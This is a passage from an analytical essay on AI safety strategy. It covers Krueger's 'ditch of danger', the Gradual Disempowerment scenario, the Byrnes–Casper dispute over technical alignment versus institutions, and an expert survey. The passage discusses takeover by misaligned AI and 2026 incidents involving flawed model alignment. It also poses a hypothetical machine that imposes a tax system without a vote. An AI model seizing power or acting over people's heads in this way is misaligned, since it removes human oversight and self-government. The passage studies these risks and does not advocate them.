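Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over that of an average person, but he remained very worried about later systems. The second premise of the priority argument therefore holds up well, though most of the evidence cited here comes from one company's tests of its own models.

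### What would a solution leave unsolved?

Even if the research succeeds, whoever uses it has to accept some loss of performance. Krueger expects this loss to persist, and to be greatest where people have to approve what a machine does. An organisation may spend weeks discussing a result that the machine could act on in milliseconds, so waiting for people becomes a bigger disadvantage as machines get faster. He dislikes the popular term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system.

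Existential safety is also a common good, which means that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, nearly all of them outside the company. If developers took a million independent risks of this size, the chance of a catastrophe would be

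1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Partial technical progress can make this worse. A badly aligned system is too unreliable for anyone to want, which makes it safe in one respect. A somewhat better system is useful enough to give its owner a strong reason to release it, but it is still not trustworthy. Krueger calls this pattern the "ditch of danger". In the formula above, research that stops short of an adequate method can lower *c* without completing *b*. This is an argument for setting rules on release before the research is finished.

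An aligned system also serves somebody in particular. Krueger asked his audience to imagine that everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. People would exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. Then he imagined that only Sam Altman woke up smarter, by a factor of a million. Systems that obey their users would lead to something like the first scenario, and systems that obey their developer would lead to something like the second. He thought society might adapt to the first if the change were smooth enough, but he didn't see either as a solution.

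*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a danger that could remain even if every AI system did what it was told. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

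If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. A company or ministry that replaces a department with AI gets the cheaper service it asked for. Strikes lose their effect, wages stop being the main way people share in the wealth, and the state comes to rely on taxes from AI companies. Citizens might then ask the state to protect their incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make them more dependent on a state that is becoming less dependent on them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Even if no machine rebels, people might eventually be unable to secure basic necessities.

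Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting what AI may own or decide, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also want research on what it would mean to align a whole society of people and machines. They acknowledge that limits on AI cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them, and that a country that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. They also suggest an AI delegate that faithfully represents a person's interests. Building one would need the kind of alignment research that the priority argument defends, so alignment is still necessary in their scenario, even though it isn't sufficient.

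The scenario may also underestimate resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, as if nobody would organise against them. He expects that well before the most advanced systems arrive, people will react to what they think AI will do, perhaps with serious social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, but argued that pressure in one part of society would weaken the defences in another. Neither side can say how strong the resistance would be. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance would be most effective early on, while employers and governments still need human work, and some institutional measures would therefore have their own deadline.

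### Byrnes against Casper

Casper, who later helped lead the technical Singapore Consensus, went further and described safety as a permanent institutional task. He argued that if humanity survives the arrival of transformative AI, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He considered a monopoly unlikely, since no country used nuclear weapons to take over the world in the 1940s. If AI spreads, some developers will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious, whatever methods they have. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he pointed to nuclear weapons as a dependable technology that remains dangerous for institutional reasons. He wanted the field to prioritise government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

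Byrnes objected that hardly anyone working on technical alignment thinks solving it would be enough, and asked Casper whom he was arguing against. Casper answered that much of the community, including most people who study scalable oversight, interpretability and deception, acts as if alignment were enough. Byrnes called this circular, because Casper had picked out people who do technical work and then observed that they do technical work. He guessed that 80,000 Hours steered people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical research.

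A talk that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave in September 2025 fits both descriptions. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) said that the parts of the problem outside the technical level were "also crucially important", but that he would concentrate on the technical part. Every speaker has to choose a subject, and Casper's complaint is about the sum of many such choices, so a single talk cannot confirm or refute it.

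They disagreed more sharply when Byrnes argued that alignment was at least necessary. Casper replied that it was "more likely than not" that people were already good enough at it. He doubted that a catastrophe would begin with people who were following the best safety practices of their day. Byrnes agreed that this was unlikely but drew a different conclusion. He noted that some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but that inventing the equipment used in the safest laboratories was still not a waste of time. He thought one group should improve the equipment and make it cheaper while another campaigns for its use.

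Casper then said that he had never meant that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He was addressing the leading companies and their allies, who he thought gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that alignment is nearly good enough, and Byrnes could accept much of it. Byrnes had already suggested that Casper write two posts, one arguing that alignment is easy and the other, which Byrnes would have agreed with, arguing that institutions are unprepared.

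The incidents of 2026 partly support each of them. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, the sort of lapse Casper had in mind, but also found fault with the models' alignment. That second finding, together with Lindsey's assessment, makes it hard to argue that existing alignment methods are good enough.

### What 17 experts said

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which predates this exchange, is the best available record of what people in the field believed. Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 experts for it between March 2023 and February 2024 and counted how many raised or supported each view.

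| View | In favour | Explicitly against |
|---|---|---|
| The main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI | 7 | 2 |
| Technical solutions are important for preventing a catastrophe | 8 | None reported |
| Regulation is important for preventing one | 7 | 2 |
| Interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| The field has been too insular | 8 | None reported |
| The field neglected policy and public outreach | 3 | None reported |

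McLean did not discuss every subject with everyone, so the other nine did not necessarily disagree with the eight. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews also predate much of the growth in governance work.

Even so, they support Byrnes's claim that few people thought alignment was enough. Almost as many experts named regulation as named technical solutions. The two overlapped, since five of the eight who wanted technical solutions had in mind safety tests, which a regulator could require. One expert thought that if the first five or so human-level systems were aligned, they might stop an unaligned sixth from seizing power, but Daniel Filan, another expert, was sceptical.

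The interviews offer some support for Casper's view of the field's past. Jamie Bernardi attributed the neglect of policy to distrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. The campaigner Holly Elmore suspected that people in the field unconsciously wanted the answer to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

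Most of the dispute in the comments on Casper's essay is about facts: how well alignment methods will work on later systems, how the field divides its effort, and how far AI will spread. One commenter made another factual claim that, if true, would settle that technical research comes first. He argued that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems, so once people have very capable machines that they can control, today's institutional problems will look quite different and many will be solvable. On this view, the struggle will last a few decades at most, and what matters most is ending it with machines that share people's aims.

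This argument depends on a large assumption about whom the machines will serve in the meantime. Rivals may fail to cooperate because they want incompatible things, and giving each of them better advice will not change that. The first owners of such machines might also prefer to keep the institutions that made them powerful. Casper suspected the argument depended on a small group taking control of the world. The commenter denied this and said people could use greater intelligence to solve their problems honestly, with less harm than in the past.

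Casper and the commenter also differed about what institutions are for. The commenter cared whether institutions made good decisions and placed no value on preserving the existing ones. Casper had opened his essay with a line from Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, who want deliberation to be the goal of AI safety as well as its procedure. Suppose a perfectly aligned machine designed a fairer tax system than any parliament would, and put it into effect without a vote. Someone who judges institutions by their results would have little reason to object, but someone who thinks people are entitled to govern themselves would object however fair the system was.
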